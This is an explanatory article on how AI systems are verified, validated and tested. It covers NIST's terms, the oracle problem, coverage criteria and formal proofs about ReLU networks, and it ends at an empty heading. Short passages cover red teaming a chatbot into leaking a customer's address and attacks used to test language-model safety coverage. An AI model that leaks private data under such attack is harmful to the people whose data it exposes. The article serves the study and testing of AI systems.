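# Verification, Validation and Operational Testing of AI Systems: Missing Theory and Interim Practice

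## What verification, validation and operational testing mean

Verification, validation and operational testing are checks that engineers carry out before people depend on a system. Verification is checking that the system meets its specification, the statement of required behaviour its builders worked from. Validation is checking that it meets the needs of its intended use. In operational testing, people like the eventual users operate the complete system in conditions close to the real ones. For conventional machines and software, engineers have a good deal of theory that lets them infer behaviour in service from a limited number of tests. Companies and governments deploy artificial intelligence (AI) systems that learn from data even though much of that theory is missing for them.

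### Two questions and a diagram

Barry Boehm, an American software engineer, summarized the difference between verification and validation in two questions in a 1984 article: "Am I building the product right?" and "Am I building the right product?" He had already taken up the subject in a conference paper, *Guidelines for verifying and validating software requirements and design specifications* (Boehm, 1979). The questions are easy to remember but imprecise. Even the 1984 article formally defined validation as evaluating finished software for compliance with its requirements, which later definitions call verification. *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, a National Academies review of Space Shuttle software, traces verification to the Latin *veritas*, truth, and validation to *valere*, to be worth. It also notes that software practitioners of the time treated the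 two as a single activity.

Pezzè and Young (2008) draw a firmer line in *A Framework for Test and Analysis*, defining verification as a comparison of two descriptions, such as a program and its specification. Validation compares a description, or the running system, with what people actually need. A specification should be precise enough that nobody can dispute whether a given behaviour complies. Needs are rarely that precise, so validation takes human judgement and leaves room for disagreement. Pezzè and Young call a system dependable if it matches its specification and useful if it meets its actual goals. Because people can make mistakes when writing specifications, a dependable system may not be useful.

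The V-model, a diagram that German and American engineers developed independently in the 1980s, shows where each kind of check falls in a project. An invented example is a drone that photographs road bridges and marks the cracks for human inspectors. The left arm of the V runs down from the general to the particular. It starts at the top with the bridge authority's need to close or repair a dangerous bridge in time. The next level is a specification for the whole drone, including a requirement that it find at least 95% of the cracks in a set of test photographs. The lower levels are specifications for the subsystems (camera, flight control, crack detector, the inspectors' tablet) and their components.

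At the bottom of the V, the engineers build the components. Going up the right arm, they test each component, join components into subsystems and test those, test the assembled drone, and finally hand it to users for acceptance. Each stage on the right is compared with the stage at the same height on the left. Most of these comparisons are verification, because they check something built against something written. The comparison at the top, between the delivered drone and the authority's needs, is validation. Pezzè and Young also count checking whether the system specification reflects the needs as validation, and this can happen much earlier, on the left arm alone.

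### One drone, three verdicts

The drone's crack detector is a learned model. In a conventional program, a programmer writes the rules that turn an input into an output. For a learned model, the programmer writes only a general formula with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, and a training procedure sets them. The procedure applies the formula to a photograph that people have labelled as showing a crack or not, compares the output with the label, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over many thousands of photographs. The resulting model can be very accurate, but it contains no written rule for what a crack looks like. The language models behind chatbots work on the same principle, with text instead of photographs and far more parameters.

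Before delivery, the manufacturer runs the detector on photographs that contain 1,000 known cracks, and it finds 960, or 96%. The requirement is 95%, so the drone passes verification. An engineer at the bridge authority then sorts the 40 misses by type. Ten are shallow surface cracks in concrete. The other 30 are fatigue cracks at steel welds, the kind that closes bridges, and the detector missed every weld crack in the set. The drone fails validation even though the verification was done correctly, because the requirement counted all cracks equally and weld cracks matter more to the authority.

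Suppose the manufacturer gathers photographs of weld cracks, retrains the detector and fixes the problem. The authority then gives the drone to its own inspectors for a month of ordinary work. In rain, wet streaks on the concrete set off false alerts. Inspectors near the end of a long shift begin to dismiss alerts without looking, and some of those alerts are real. The drone fails operational testing, although the detector still finds the cracks. The failure comes from the combination of the detector, the weather and tired inspectors, and testing the detector on photographs would not have revealed it.

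Engineers distinguish operational testing from developmental testing, which finds faults and guides the design while a system is still taking shape. *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a National Academies study for the US Department of the Air Force (DAF), describes how the two fit together for aircraft. Developmental tests start with components and work up to the integrated system, checking technical performance against the contract. Operational tests measure whether representative personnel can accomplish a mission with the system in its planned environment. Traditionally the phases do not overlap, and an aircraft that fails its operational tests goes back to developmental testing.

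Developmental testing often coincides with verification, and operational testing with validation, but they are not the same distinction. In the drone example, the engineer who sorted the missed cracks was validating the drone without real inspectors or a real bridge. If the contract had required inspectors to act on 90% of true alerts in all weathers, the month of field trials would also have verified the drone against that clause.

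Having someone outside the manufacturer look at the misses also mattered. The Shuttle committee of the National Academies split the independence of checkers into technical, managerial and financial parts. For technical independence, the checkers should have had no hand in the development and should form their own understanding of the problem. For managerial independence, they should decide what to examine and with which techniques, and for financial independence, the developers should not control their budget. Some arrangements gave up part of this independence for speed, because a team far from the developers takes longer to get findings to them.

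### NIST's table of terms

In July 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tried to settle what these terms mean for AI. NIST's *Outline* (2025), a preliminary text for a future standard, covers testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). It takes its wording for verification and validation from ISO 9000, the international family of quality management standards, and arranges the four terms as follows.

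| Term | Place in the scheme | Definition, condensed | Example in the outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | The general activity | Determining whether, or how far, something meets stated criteria, by a clear and documented method | An organisation compares software vendors to find the best one for its needs |
| Verification | Evaluation with a particular goal | Ensuring that what the developers produced meets the requirements they started from | A supplier seeks confirmation that its AI system meets the client's specifications |
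| Validation | Evaluation with a particular goal | Ensuring that the product meets the requirements of its intended use | A buyer checks that an AI system meets its business needs |
| Testing | One method of evaluation among many | Measuring stated characteristics by a specified, repeatable procedure | Someone counts how many inputs from a fixed dataset draw the standard response |

Verification is thus a goal, while testing is a method. An engineer can verify a system without testing it, for example by reviewing its design against its requirements, and can also use a test for validation. Interviewing users is another method, and NIST describes a hypothetical evaluation that starts with interviews and then measures the system against the needs they reveal.

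Validation requires more knowledge than verification. According to NIST, whoever validates a system must know its intended use, the context of that use and the particular requirements of the organisation that will own it. With AI, developers and end users often each have only part of the knowledge needed. A model's developer understands how it was built but seldom sees how resellers and end users use it, while the end user knows the job but lacks the developer's technical insight.

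None of this redefines the words for AI. Oak Ridge National Laboratory took the same position in *Verification and Validation of Systems in which AI is a Key Element*, keeping the high-level definitions as they are while saying that the methods have to change. But the wording is not fully agreed. In August 2026, NIST still listed the TEVV standard as a draft outline. That month it again asked for public comments on its definitions of all four terms, in *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, a separate draft on how to put together an evaluation.

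### Other meanings of "validation"

Machine-learning researchers use the word "validation" to mean part of building a model, rather than checking that it is fit for use. They commonly divide their labelled data into three sets. They train the model on the training set, then tune it on the validation set by choosing between versions and adjusting settings such as the speed of training. They hold back the test set until the end and use it to measure the final accuracy. Because the validation set is used to tune the model, a good result on it is weak evidence of how the finished model will perform in service.

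In medicine, "validation" ordinarily means confirming that a finished method is accurate, but papers on medical AI also use the word in its machine-learning sense, for tuning a model still in development. *Inconsistency in the use of the term "validation"* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2020) covers 201 papers on deep learning (the dominant kind of machine learning) for diagnosis from medical images. "Validation" meant tuning in 118 of them, the final test in 74, and both in 9. One team set aside 45 cases for "validation" and a separate 95 for an independent test. A different team chose its best model on a "tuning set" and measured performance on a "validation set". A reader who mistakes a tuning result for a final one will overestimate the model, because accuracy on suitable outside data tends to be lower, often by a wide margin.

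Even a proper final test may fall short of validation in the engineer's sense. Kim and colleagues distinguish internal testing, which uses cases set aside from the same collection as the training data, from external testing, which uses independent data that represent the patients a clinic will see. If all the drone's photographs came from a dozen concrete bridges in one dry region, testing the detector on some that were held back would not show how well it works on a steel bridge on the coast.

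Validity, a third related term, is a property of the test, not of the system. A test has construct validity to the degree that it measures the quality it is named after. A "crack detection" test has little construct validity if a detector can score well by picking out any dark lines. NIST lists validity and validation as separate terms.

### Benchmarks and red teams

The definitions are harder to apply to the evaluations that AI developers publish most often. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks on which developers score their models, and it fits NIST's example of testing almost word for word. Suppose a language model answers 88% of a set of medical questions correctly. This result doesn't verify the model, because there was no required score. If a hospital's contract required at least 85% on the same questions, the same result would verify that the model meets that clause. To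 validate the model for the hospital, somebody would still have to show that the questions resemble what the staff will ask and that correct answers help them do their work.

Hugging Face (2025), a company that hosts AI models, told NIST that AI evaluation is not limited to TEVV, and its examples included benchmarking, safety-focused evaluations and exploratory testing. The objection seems to be mostly about terminology in the case of benchmarking, since people use benchmarks largely to compare models, and NIST's own example of evaluation is a comparison of vendors. Exploratory testing is harder to fit under NIST's definition of evaluation, which requires criteria and a documented method, because testers may begin exploring with neither.

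Red teaming, in which people attack a system or try to provoke it into misbehaving, is often exploratory in this way. NIST says that some common uses of the term in AI conflict with one another and with its use in other fields. Improvised red teaming is not testing in the strict sense, because nobody could repeat the procedure, but its findings can still be important evidence. If a chatbot's specification prohibits revealing a customer's address, one revealed address shows that the chatbot fails verification. If the red team finds a harmful behaviour that no requirement mentions, the specification is incomplete, which matters for validation.

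A red team that finds nothing establishes much less. Pezzè and Young call testing an "optimistic" technique, meaning that it may accept faulty programs, because no finite number of tests can guarantee correctness. This applies even more to red teaming, whose thoroughness depends on the skill and patience of the people doing it.

### A formal theory of the difference

Engineers have disagreed for decades about whether one activity can verify and validate at the same time. In *A Theory-driven Interpretation and Elaboration of Verification and Validation*, Kannan and Salado (2025) tried to settle the question with logic. They treat both activities as ways of building knowledge. Verification gathers information about a system, and validation gathers information about how the system operates together with other systems. They use dynamic epistemic modal logic, a formal system for describing what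 someone knows or believes before and after an event. $K(p)$ means that the engineer knows $p$, $B(p)$ that the engineer believes $p$, and $[v]$ that activity $v$ has taken place.

The theory separates goals, needs and requirements. Goals are what the people with a stake in the system want. Needs are the written account of the outcomes they want, and requirements state what the system must do to bring those outcomes about. A system is verified if, for every requirement, there are adequate criteria and the evidence gives the engineer a level of confidence that reaches a threshold $\tau$. It is "proxy-valid" if the same holds for every written need. It is valid only if its outcomes satisfy every actual goal. By these definitions, most of what engineers call validation establishes proxy-validity, because they check the system against a written document.

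The result on overlap takes three steps. Let $\theta$ be a requirement, $N$ the set of needs, and $\varphi_e$ the evidence that a sound verification activity $v$ produces. Knowing the evidence leads to belief that the system meets the requirement:

$$[v]K(\varphi_e) \models B(\theta)$$

If the requirement is sufficient for the needs, then belief in the one leads to belief in the other:

$$B(\theta) \models B(N)$$

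Combining the two gives $[v]K(\varphi_e) \models B(N)$, so the verification activity also works as validation. This inference fails if the requirements are not sufficient for the needs. Conversely, a validation activity supports belief in the requirements only if the requirements are necessary for the needs.

The drone's 95% requirement is neither sufficient nor necessary for meeting the authority's need. A detector can satisfy it while missing every weld crack, and one that found all the weld cracks but only 80% of the harmless cracks would serve the authority well despite failing it. Under the theory, the verified 96% is therefore no reason to believe that the drone meets the authority's need.

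In Kannan and Salado's account, whether a verification activity also validates depends on how well the requirements were derived from the needs, which answers the old question about overlap. Engineers cannot use their logic to judge whether the derivation was good, because it assumes sufficiency. It also gives no value for $\tau$ and no way to compute confidence from a test score. Kannan and Salado leave partial evidence to future work, which is a serious gap for AI because, according to NIST, evaluators will often have only probabilistic findings.

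The heading of one of their theorems is also too strong. According to the heading, a proxy-valid system cannot be valid if the written needs are wrong, but a system might satisfy by luck a goal that nobody wrote down. The formal statement beneath it is weaker and more plausible, namely that some system exists that meets all the written needs and still fails a goal.

### What conventional testing relies on

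Engineers who test a conventional system assume that it stays the same, that they can test its parts separately and that it has a written requirement. Each of these assumptions may be false for a learned model.

A test result describes a system at the time of the test. For a steel beam or a finished program, the result usually stays valid for a long time. For a learned model it can go out of date sooner, because developers retrain models as conditions change, some models keep learning in use, and new kinds of input appear. The National Academies committee called it a certainty that deployed models will meet conditions absent from their training data. It concluded that the Air Force's sharp division between developmental and operational testing, which had worked for some 70 years, fails for AI.

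The V-model gets its shape from testing parts separately. Engineers can still test the drone's camera and flight control this way, and Oak Ridge proposes treating the AI element as one more subsystem and checking it along with its interfaces. This approach stops working inside the model, where there are only parameters, and no single parameter has a function that anyone could specify or test. NIST also points out that a model's unpredictable behaviour makes it hard to reason about its effect on whatever other engineers build on top of it.

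The written requirement is the hardest of these to replace. The manufacturer could write "find 95% of cracks", but that only sets an overall detection rate. It trained a model because it could not write down which patterns of pixels are cracks. So no one can tell from the specification whether the detector's answer for any one photograph is right, and a person has to look at the photograph and decide.

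## Specification and coverage: defining correct behaviour and choosing test cases

The drone manufacturer's difficulty in specifying a crack is an example of a general problem. Developers often use machine learning because nobody can write a specification for the task. Verification requires a specification, so nobody can fully verify a system built for such a task, that is, establish that it behaves correctly on every input it could receive.

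Learned components make AI systems hard to test. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) classes hand-written AI programs, such as expert systems and grammar checkers, as "just software", to which standard testing methods apply. According to the guidebook, comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many learned components, partly because small changes in the input can alter the output.

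### Pedestrians and summaries

The correct behaviour of a car's pedestrian detector is easy to state, even though nobody can list the arrangements of pixels that show a pedestrian. The detector should report a pedestrian whenever a person on foot is within, say, 50 metres. Anyone at the scene can tell whether its answer is correct. For the few awkward cases, such as a child on a scooter or a reflection in a shop window, the engineers can write down a decision.

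The claim that nobody can write a specification is only partly true here. People have no procedure for getting the correct answer from the pixels, but they do have a criterion for judging an answer. The conclusion still holds, because the criterion refers to the street, while the detector receives only an image. A program that checked the detector's answers on all possible images would need the procedure that nobody can write. The number of images engineers can check is therefore limited by the number of people available to look at them.

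Summarisation also lacks a complete criterion for correct output. Two good summaries of the same report may have no sentence in common, and competent editors may disagree about which is better, because that depends on who will read it and why. Some requirements are easy to write, such as a limit of 200 words, no figures that are absent from the source, and no invented names. A summary can meet all of these and still omit the most important finding. Judging quality is therefore mostly a matter of validation, since there is little specification to verify against.

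The argument does not cover all machine learning. Developers sometimes train a model to imitate a calculation they can write out, such as a slow physical simulation, and that calculation can then serve as the specification. Even without a full specification, developers can sometimes prove that a network satisfies a partial one.

One reply to the argument is that the examples are the specification. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes learned components as "specified by their training data". The data do shape what a model learns, but 10,000 labelled street scenes define the correct output only for those scenes. A detector that had memorized them would meet this specification perfectly and might still fail on a new street. The National Academies' resulting practical advice is more useful. They recommend that engineers write requirements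 for what data to collect and how good the data must be, though the tools for doing so still need work.

### The oracle problem and its partial solutions

A test consists of an input and a test oracle, the software engineering term for a way to decide whether the output is correct. For a program that adds numbers, the oracle can be another calculator. For a learned model it is often a person, and sometimes not even an expert can decide. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of software that detects malicious files. A security professional will have trouble judging a file without running it. The lack of a reliable and affordable oracle is called the test-oracle problem.

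Well-chosen test inputs are of little use without a good oracle. Hamidi and Konstantinou (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, collected more than 6,000 faulty programs written by language models and examined how well automatically generated tests caught the faults. Detection rates were often near zero. Some tests triggered the faulty behaviour, but their oracles did not flag it as wrong. These were ordinary programs, for which correct behaviour is usually easier to define than for a learned model.

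The usual substitute is a set of examples that people have labelled with the right answers. This leaves every other input unchecked, along with any mistakes in the labels. *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (Chandrasekaran, Cody and colleagues, 2023) points out that conventional software normally has to pass every test, whereas a learned model only has to score above a threshold that the engineers choose. The threshold does not limit which cases the model may get wrong, so the drone could pass while missing every weld crack. For summaries, the label would be a summary written by an editor, and a good summary that differs from it may get a poor mark.

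Testers can sometimes find an error without knowing the correct output. Pei and colleagues gave a self-driving model from the chip company Nvidia a photograph of a road, and it correctly chose to steer left. Given a slightly darker version, it chose to steer right, into the guardrail. A tester can see that something is wrong without knowing the correct steering angle, because slight darkening should not reverse the steering. A metamorphic relation is a rule like this about how the output should change, or stay the same, when the input changes in a known way. For a system that summarises articles, one such rule might be that replacing a company's name throughout an article should change the name in the summary but not the account of events.

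Metamorphic tests cannot catch consistent errors. A detector that never reports a pedestrian gives the same answer for the bright image and the dark one, so it passes. When two outputs violate a relation, at least one of them is wrong, but the test does not show which. The relation itself may also be false, since nobody could see the pedestrian in a dark enough photograph. Chandrasekaran and colleagues conclude that the method's effectiveness depends on the quality of the relations, and that finding good ones takes strong knowledge of the field.

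DeepXplore found the guardrail error by a related method, differential testing, which runs several models on the same input and treats disagreement as a sign of a fault. This method requires several models for the same task, and it misses any faults they all share, which are likely if the models were trained on similar photographs.

Explicit prohibitions cover particular kinds of failure. For example, a summary that breaks the rule "Never state a figure that is absent from the source" clearly fails, whatever else a good summary requires. But a system can obey such prohibitions without doing its job. An empty summary contains no false figures, and a car that never moves hits no pedestrians. Some important prohibitions are also hard to state exactly. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, note that a goal in ordinary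 language is less specific than the property a formal proof requires. They therefore propose rules for narrow matters, such as which kinds of action need prior authorization.

An operational design domain states the conditions in which a system should work, for instance dry motorways in daylight at up to 100 km/h. It narrows the range of inputs that need an oracle, but doesn't define correct behaviour for those inputs. Testers can draw scenarios from the domain and report how much of it they have covered. Richard and colleagues observe that without a stated domain, there is no denominator for calculating coverage. Tests inside the domain don't show what happens when the car leaves it, for example by driving into fog.

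Some domains are much easier to define than others. A driving system's domain can be described reasonably well by listing roads, weather and speeds. Richard and colleagues doubt that anyone could define the domain of military command equally well, because an adversary tries to create conditions that nobody listed. For a summarizer, "English news articles of up to 2,000 words" is a clear limit, but it rules out almost none of the things that could go wrong. Even for driving, "light rain" may be hard to turn into test images because, according to the National Academies, a change in the weather often cannot be described as a set of simple changes to an image.

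Another language model can also act as the oracle by grading outputs against written instructions. Richard and colleagues report that rewording the instructions without changing their meaning can change such a judge's verdicts on AI agents. They recommend the method more for exploration and sorting cases than for certification. The oracle problem remains, because people would have to check the judge's verdicts before relying on them.

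### Choosing a few tests to stand for many

Even with a perfect oracle, nobody could run every possible test, so testers look for inputs that can represent others. Suppose the drone must fly home when its battery falls below 20%. A tester can divide the battery levels into two equivalence classes, below 20% and 20% or more, assuming the program treats all values in a class alike. One test from each class might then be enough, say at 10% and 60%. But programmers often get comparisons slightly wrong, so the tester adds the boundary values 19%, 20% and 21%. If the programmer wrote "at most 20" instead of "below 20", only the test at 20% will expose the mistake.

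For a conventional program the assumption is reasonable, because the code probably contains a comparison that divides the levels in much the same way. A learned model has boundaries too, but the tester doesn't know where they are and has no such reason to expect them to match the test classes. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that judges whether two questions mean the same thing. Misspelling "How" as "Htow" left its answer unchanged, but misspelling "medicine" as "medicwne" reversed it. Most testers would have put both misspellings in the same class.

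Combinatorial testing deals with conditions that may cause trouble together. Suppose a tester varies three conditions for the drone: dry or wet, day or dusk, steel or concrete. There are eight combinations, but four tests include every pair of values:

| Test | Weather | Light | Material |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dry | Day | Steel |
| 2 | Dry | Dusk | Concrete |
| 3 | Wet | Day | Concrete |
| 4 | Wet | Dusk | Steel |

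The saving grows quickly with the number of conditions. Ten factors with four values each give $4^{10} = 1{,}048{,}576$ combinations. Any two of the factors have $4 \times 4 = 16$ pairs of values, and a single test can include only one of those pairs, so at least 16 tests are necessary. A simple construction does it with 28:

1. For five factors with four values each, there is a known arrangement of 16 tests that includes every pair of values. Use it for factors 1 to 5.
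2. In the same 16 tests, let factor 6 copy factor 1, factor 7 copy factor 2, and so on. The only pairs still missing are those in which a factor and its copy have different values.
3. Add 12 tests, one for each ordered choice of two different values. Give the first value to factors 1 to 5 and the second to factors 6 to 10.

These 28 tests include all 720 pairs of values. Running them instead of a million is justified if every fault is always triggered by a single value or a pair of values, regardless of the other factors. But if the drone's detector fails only on wet concrete at dusk, it will pass all four tests in the table.

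Chandrasekaran and colleagues cite studies of software in which interactions among six or fewer factors triggered most failures. This is good evidence for combinatorial testing, but not for testing only pairs. The 28 tests include fewer than half of the 7,680 possible combinations of three values. Covering every combination of six values would take at least $4^6 = 4{,}096$ tests, and that minimum is under half a percent of all possible tests.

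Combinatorial testing also assumes that one test is enough for each combination of factors, which is not true for a learned model. Two photographs of wet concrete at dusk have the same values for all the tester's factors but may differ in every pixel, and the detector can find the crack in one and miss it in the other. The tester therefore needs many photographs for each combination and gets a failure rate, not a pass. Combinatorial testing also depends on the list of factors. If dirt on the lens causes the misses and nobody listed it, the problem may go undetected whether the tester runs 28 tests or a million.

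### Coverage of code and of neurons

Testers also measure code coverage, the share of a program's statements or branches that their tests execute. Low coverage reveals a definite gap, because tests cannot expose a fault in a line they never run. High coverage is weaker evidence that the tests are adequate, because a line can give the right result for one value and the wrong result for another.

Code coverage is a very weak measure of how thoroughly a neural network has been tested. The program mainly multiplies and adds, and it runs largely the same instructions whatever the image shows. A good detector differs from a useless one in its learned parameters, mainly weights. In most of the systems that Pei and colleagues tested, a single random input achieved 100% code coverage.

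They proposed neuron coverage instead. A neuron is a small computing unit in the network that combines numbers from other neurons, using the weights, and passes on a result. It counts as covered if at least one test drives its output above a chosen threshold $t$:

$$\mathrm{NC}(T,t)=\frac{|\{n\in N : \mathrm{out}(n,x)>t \text{ for some } x\in T\}|}{|N|}$$

Here $N$ is the set of all neurons, $T$ the set of tests, and $\mathrm{out}(n,x)$ the output of neuron $n$ for input $x$. The random inputs that had executed all of the code covered less than 10% of the neurons.

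DeepXplore searched for inputs that raised neuron coverage and made similar models disagree. It found thousands of errors in 15 models for driving, image recognition and malware detection. This is only weak evidence that raising neuron coverage helps find errors, because the search also rewarded disagreement directly.

In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues tested whether test sets with higher neuron coverage expose more errors. They took two standard attack algorithms, which make small changes to an image until a model gets it wrong, and added a term that rewarded more varied neuron activity. By adjusting this term, they generated 2,095 test sets with different levels of coverage for eight models.

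In experiments by Harel-Canada and colleagues, only 2 of 64 results showed a strong positive correlation between neuron coverage and error detection, while 33 showed a negative one. In 44 of the 64, higher coverage went with less natural-looking images. Another problem is that coverage depends on how active a neuron must be to count as covered. In a six-neuron illustration, raising this threshold from 0 to 0.75 reduces coverage from 67% to 17%. All the errors came from deliberate attacks, so the experiments do not establish how neuron coverage relates to ordinary failures. The researchers warn against generating tests to maximize neuron coverage, though they do not call the measure useless.

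### Coverage measures since 2025

Researchers have continued to propose alternatives. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) lists more than a dozen criteria based on neurons, layers or paths through a network. Other criteria measure how far test inputs differ from the training data, or how close they are to the boundary between two answers. *ADEPT* (Kao, Burnham and colleagues, 2026) combines representative measures in a single tool, because practitioners had found the separate research programs hard to use. The tool makes the scores easier to obtain, but researchers still need to show that the scores predict failures.

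Some of the measures are flawed even as measures of coverage. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) examines NLC, a leading criterion from 2023 that scores how widely neurons' outputs vary. Suppose two tests give a neuron the outputs +10 and −10, which have a variance of 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, so the larger test set gets a lower score. NLC's designers proposed counting a test only if it raises the score, but the result then depends on the order of the tests, and it varied by up to 10.42% in the experiments. The score also has no maximum, so a tester cannot use it to decide when to stop.

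Ren and colleagues ran the most direct recent check on whether coverage tracks errors. They applied six coverage criteria, some established and some newer, to older language models, including BERT, T5 and Llama 2. They took inputs that a model classified correctly and altered the text, producing one group that made the model give a wrong answer and a similar group that did not. If a coverage measure is sensitive to errors, adding the first group to a test set should raise coverage clearly more than adding the second. The average difference was about 0.3 percentage points, and nearly all of the increase came from the inputs being new rather than from the errors. Most of the criteria tracked the diversity of a test set fairly well, so they may help testers spot repetitive test sets.

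*Latent Space Class Dispersion* (Vekariya, Golagha and colleagues, 2025) reports a more encouraging result for image recognition. It scores a test set by how far its images lie from the average training image of their class in the network's internal representation. The paper compares this score with the results of mutation testing, in which researchers plant faults in copies of a model and count how many copies a test set can tell apart from the original. The correlation was 0.87, against 0.25 for an older measure of how unusual the test images are. The experiment used 129 faulty copies and three sets of small images: handwritten digits, house numbers and traffic signs. The result supports replacing mutation testing on such tasks with the new score, which takes less computation. It does not show whether planted faults resemble the failures that users meet.

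*RACC* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how well a set of safety tests for a language model covers different harmful concepts. The method uses a sample of harmful requests to find directions in the model's internal state that correspond to these concepts, then checks which directions the tests activate. The paper reports that effective attacks raise the coverage score, while harmless or repetitive prompts do not. A measure of safety tests should behave this way, but this does not show that a model that passes a high-scoring set of tests will be safer in use.

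*Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (2026) estimates which of a prompt's requirements a set of tests exercises. A language model processes each test with extra emphasis on one requirement. If the emphasis lowers the model's uncertainty about the test, the requirement counts as covered. A coverage score like this can reveal written requirements that the tests miss, but it offers little help with the parts of a good summary that nobody can specify.

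The positive results so far rest on faults and attacks that researchers created on purpose. Chandrasekaran and colleagues complained in 2023 that existing measures compare the tests with the training data and leave out the environment where the model will work, and the newer image and safety measures do not fill that gap. Until someone relates coverage scores to failures in service, the scores are more useful for finding holes in a test set than for approving a system. For example, a count of the combinations of conditions in the drone's test photographs might show that none has a wet steel weld at dusk, so the bridge authority would know it has no evidence about such welds. If the count showed 50 of them, the authority would still have to check how many cracks the detector found.

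## Formal verification: what can be proved about a neural network

Each test of the crack detector covers only one photograph. Formal verification uses mathematical proof to cover every input in a stated set, including inputs that nobody has run. This is possible for a neural network because its weights stay fixed after training, so the network is a fixed formula. Nobody can read a rule for cracks out of the weights, but engineers can prove properties of the formula without understanding why it works.

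### From a network to a mathematical question

An engineer begins by choosing a set $X$ of inputs and a set $S$ of forbidden outputs. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives the general form of the property to prove about a network $f$:

$$f(x) \notin S \quad \text{for every } x \in X$$

A single input in $X$ with an output in $S$ is a counterexample and disproves the property.

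Since nobody can specify the right answer for every photograph, engineers often verify local robustness instead. Suppose the detector correctly reports a crack in one photograph. Let $X$ contain every image whose pixel values all lie within 1/255 of that photograph's, which is one step on the usual brightness scale, and let $S$ contain the output "no crack". The property is then a metamorphic relation requiring that tiny changes in brightness never change the output to "no crack". If the photograph has only 1,000 pixel values, and each can go up a step, go down a step or stay the same, there are $3^{1000}$ such images, or about $10^{477}$. One proof covers all of them, but a different photograph needs its own proof.

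### A network small enough to check by hand

Many networks apply a simple function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), at each neuron. It leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero, so $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z)$. Here is a network with two of them:

$$y=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)$$

Both inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the task is to prove that $y$ always stays below 1.5.

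The simplest method tracks the range of each quantity. The difference $x_1-x_2$ lies between −1 and 1, so the first ReLU outputs a value between 0 and 1. The second does too, so their sum lies between 0 and 2. Because 2 is more than 1.5, this bound neither proves nor disproves the property. The sum can't actually reach 2, because $x_1$ would have to exceed $x_2$ and $x_2$ exceed $x_1$ at the same time.

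Splitting the problem into two cases removes the impossible combination. If $x_1$ is at least as large as $x_2$, the second ReLU outputs 0 and $y=x_1-x_2$, which is at most 1. If $x_2$ is larger, the first ReLU outputs 0 and $y=x_2-x_1$, which is also at most 1. These cases cover every input, so $y$ never exceeds 1.

There is also a way to get this result without splitting. Write $z$ for $x_1-x_2$. As long as $z$ lies between −1 and 1, each ReLU stays between two parallel lines:

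$$\tfrac{z}{2}\le \mathrm{ReLU}(z)\le \tfrac{z}{2}+\tfrac12 \qquad\qquad -\tfrac{z}{2}\le \mathrm{ReLU}(-z)\le -\tfrac{z}{2}+\tfrac12$$

When the engineer adds the two, the terms in $z$ cancel, leaving $0\le y\le 1$. The plain ranges failed because, unlike the lines, they discarded the fact that both ReLUs depend on the same difference.

Both methods are forms of bound propagation, in which a program computes bounds for each layer of the network from the bounds for the previous one, through to the output. Many tools store the bounds as zonotopes, which *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes as a good compromise between speed and precision. In a zonotope, each quantity equals a central value plus multiples of unknowns between −1 and 1. Different quantities can share unknowns, which lets terms cancel, as they did above.

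The lines still leave slack. At $z=0$ they allow any value from 0 to 0.5, although the ReLU outputs exactly 0. In a deep network the slack grows from layer to layer, and the final bounds can become too loose to prove anything. Verifiers therefore combine bound propagation with splitting, in a procedure known as branch and bound:

1. Compute bounds on the output for all of $X$. If they exclude every forbidden output, the property holds.
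2. If not, pick a ReLU and consider separately the inputs that switch it on and those that switch it off. In each part this ReLU is exactly a straight line, so the bounds get tighter.
3. Repeat for every part that remains undecided. Stop when the bounds have settled every part, when a search turns up a counterexample, or when time runs out.

A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if it always reaches an answer given enough time. Bound propagation alone is sound but incomplete. According to *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, the best verifiers are usually incomplete so that they can handle large networks.

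### Why no fast general method is known

A network with $n$ ReLUs has up to $2^n$ on/off combinations, or about $2\times10^{90}$ for 300 ReLUs. Good bounds eliminate nearly all of them in practice, but there are theoretical reasons to doubt that this will always work. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. For an NP-complete problem, anyone can check a proposed solution quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every case.

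The checking half is easy: run the network on the proposed counterexample and look at the output. For the other half, Katz and colleagues showed how to turn logic puzzles into networks. A puzzle consists of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the solver must make all the clauses true together. Let $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$ be 1 or 0 according to whether the three parts of a clause are true. One ReLU can then evaluate the clause:

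$$c = 1-\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(1-(q_1+q_2+q_3)\bigr)$$

The value $c$ is 0 if all three parts of a clause are false and 1 otherwise. The network adds up $c$ over all the clauses, and extra ReLUs keep the inputs close to 0 or 1. With 50 clauses, the sum can reach 50 only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, and these puzzles are a standard example of a hard problem.

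This result concerns the worst case. Trained networks need not resemble logic puzzles, and verifiers have checked many of them much faster than the theory suggests.

### Reluplex and the aircraft networks

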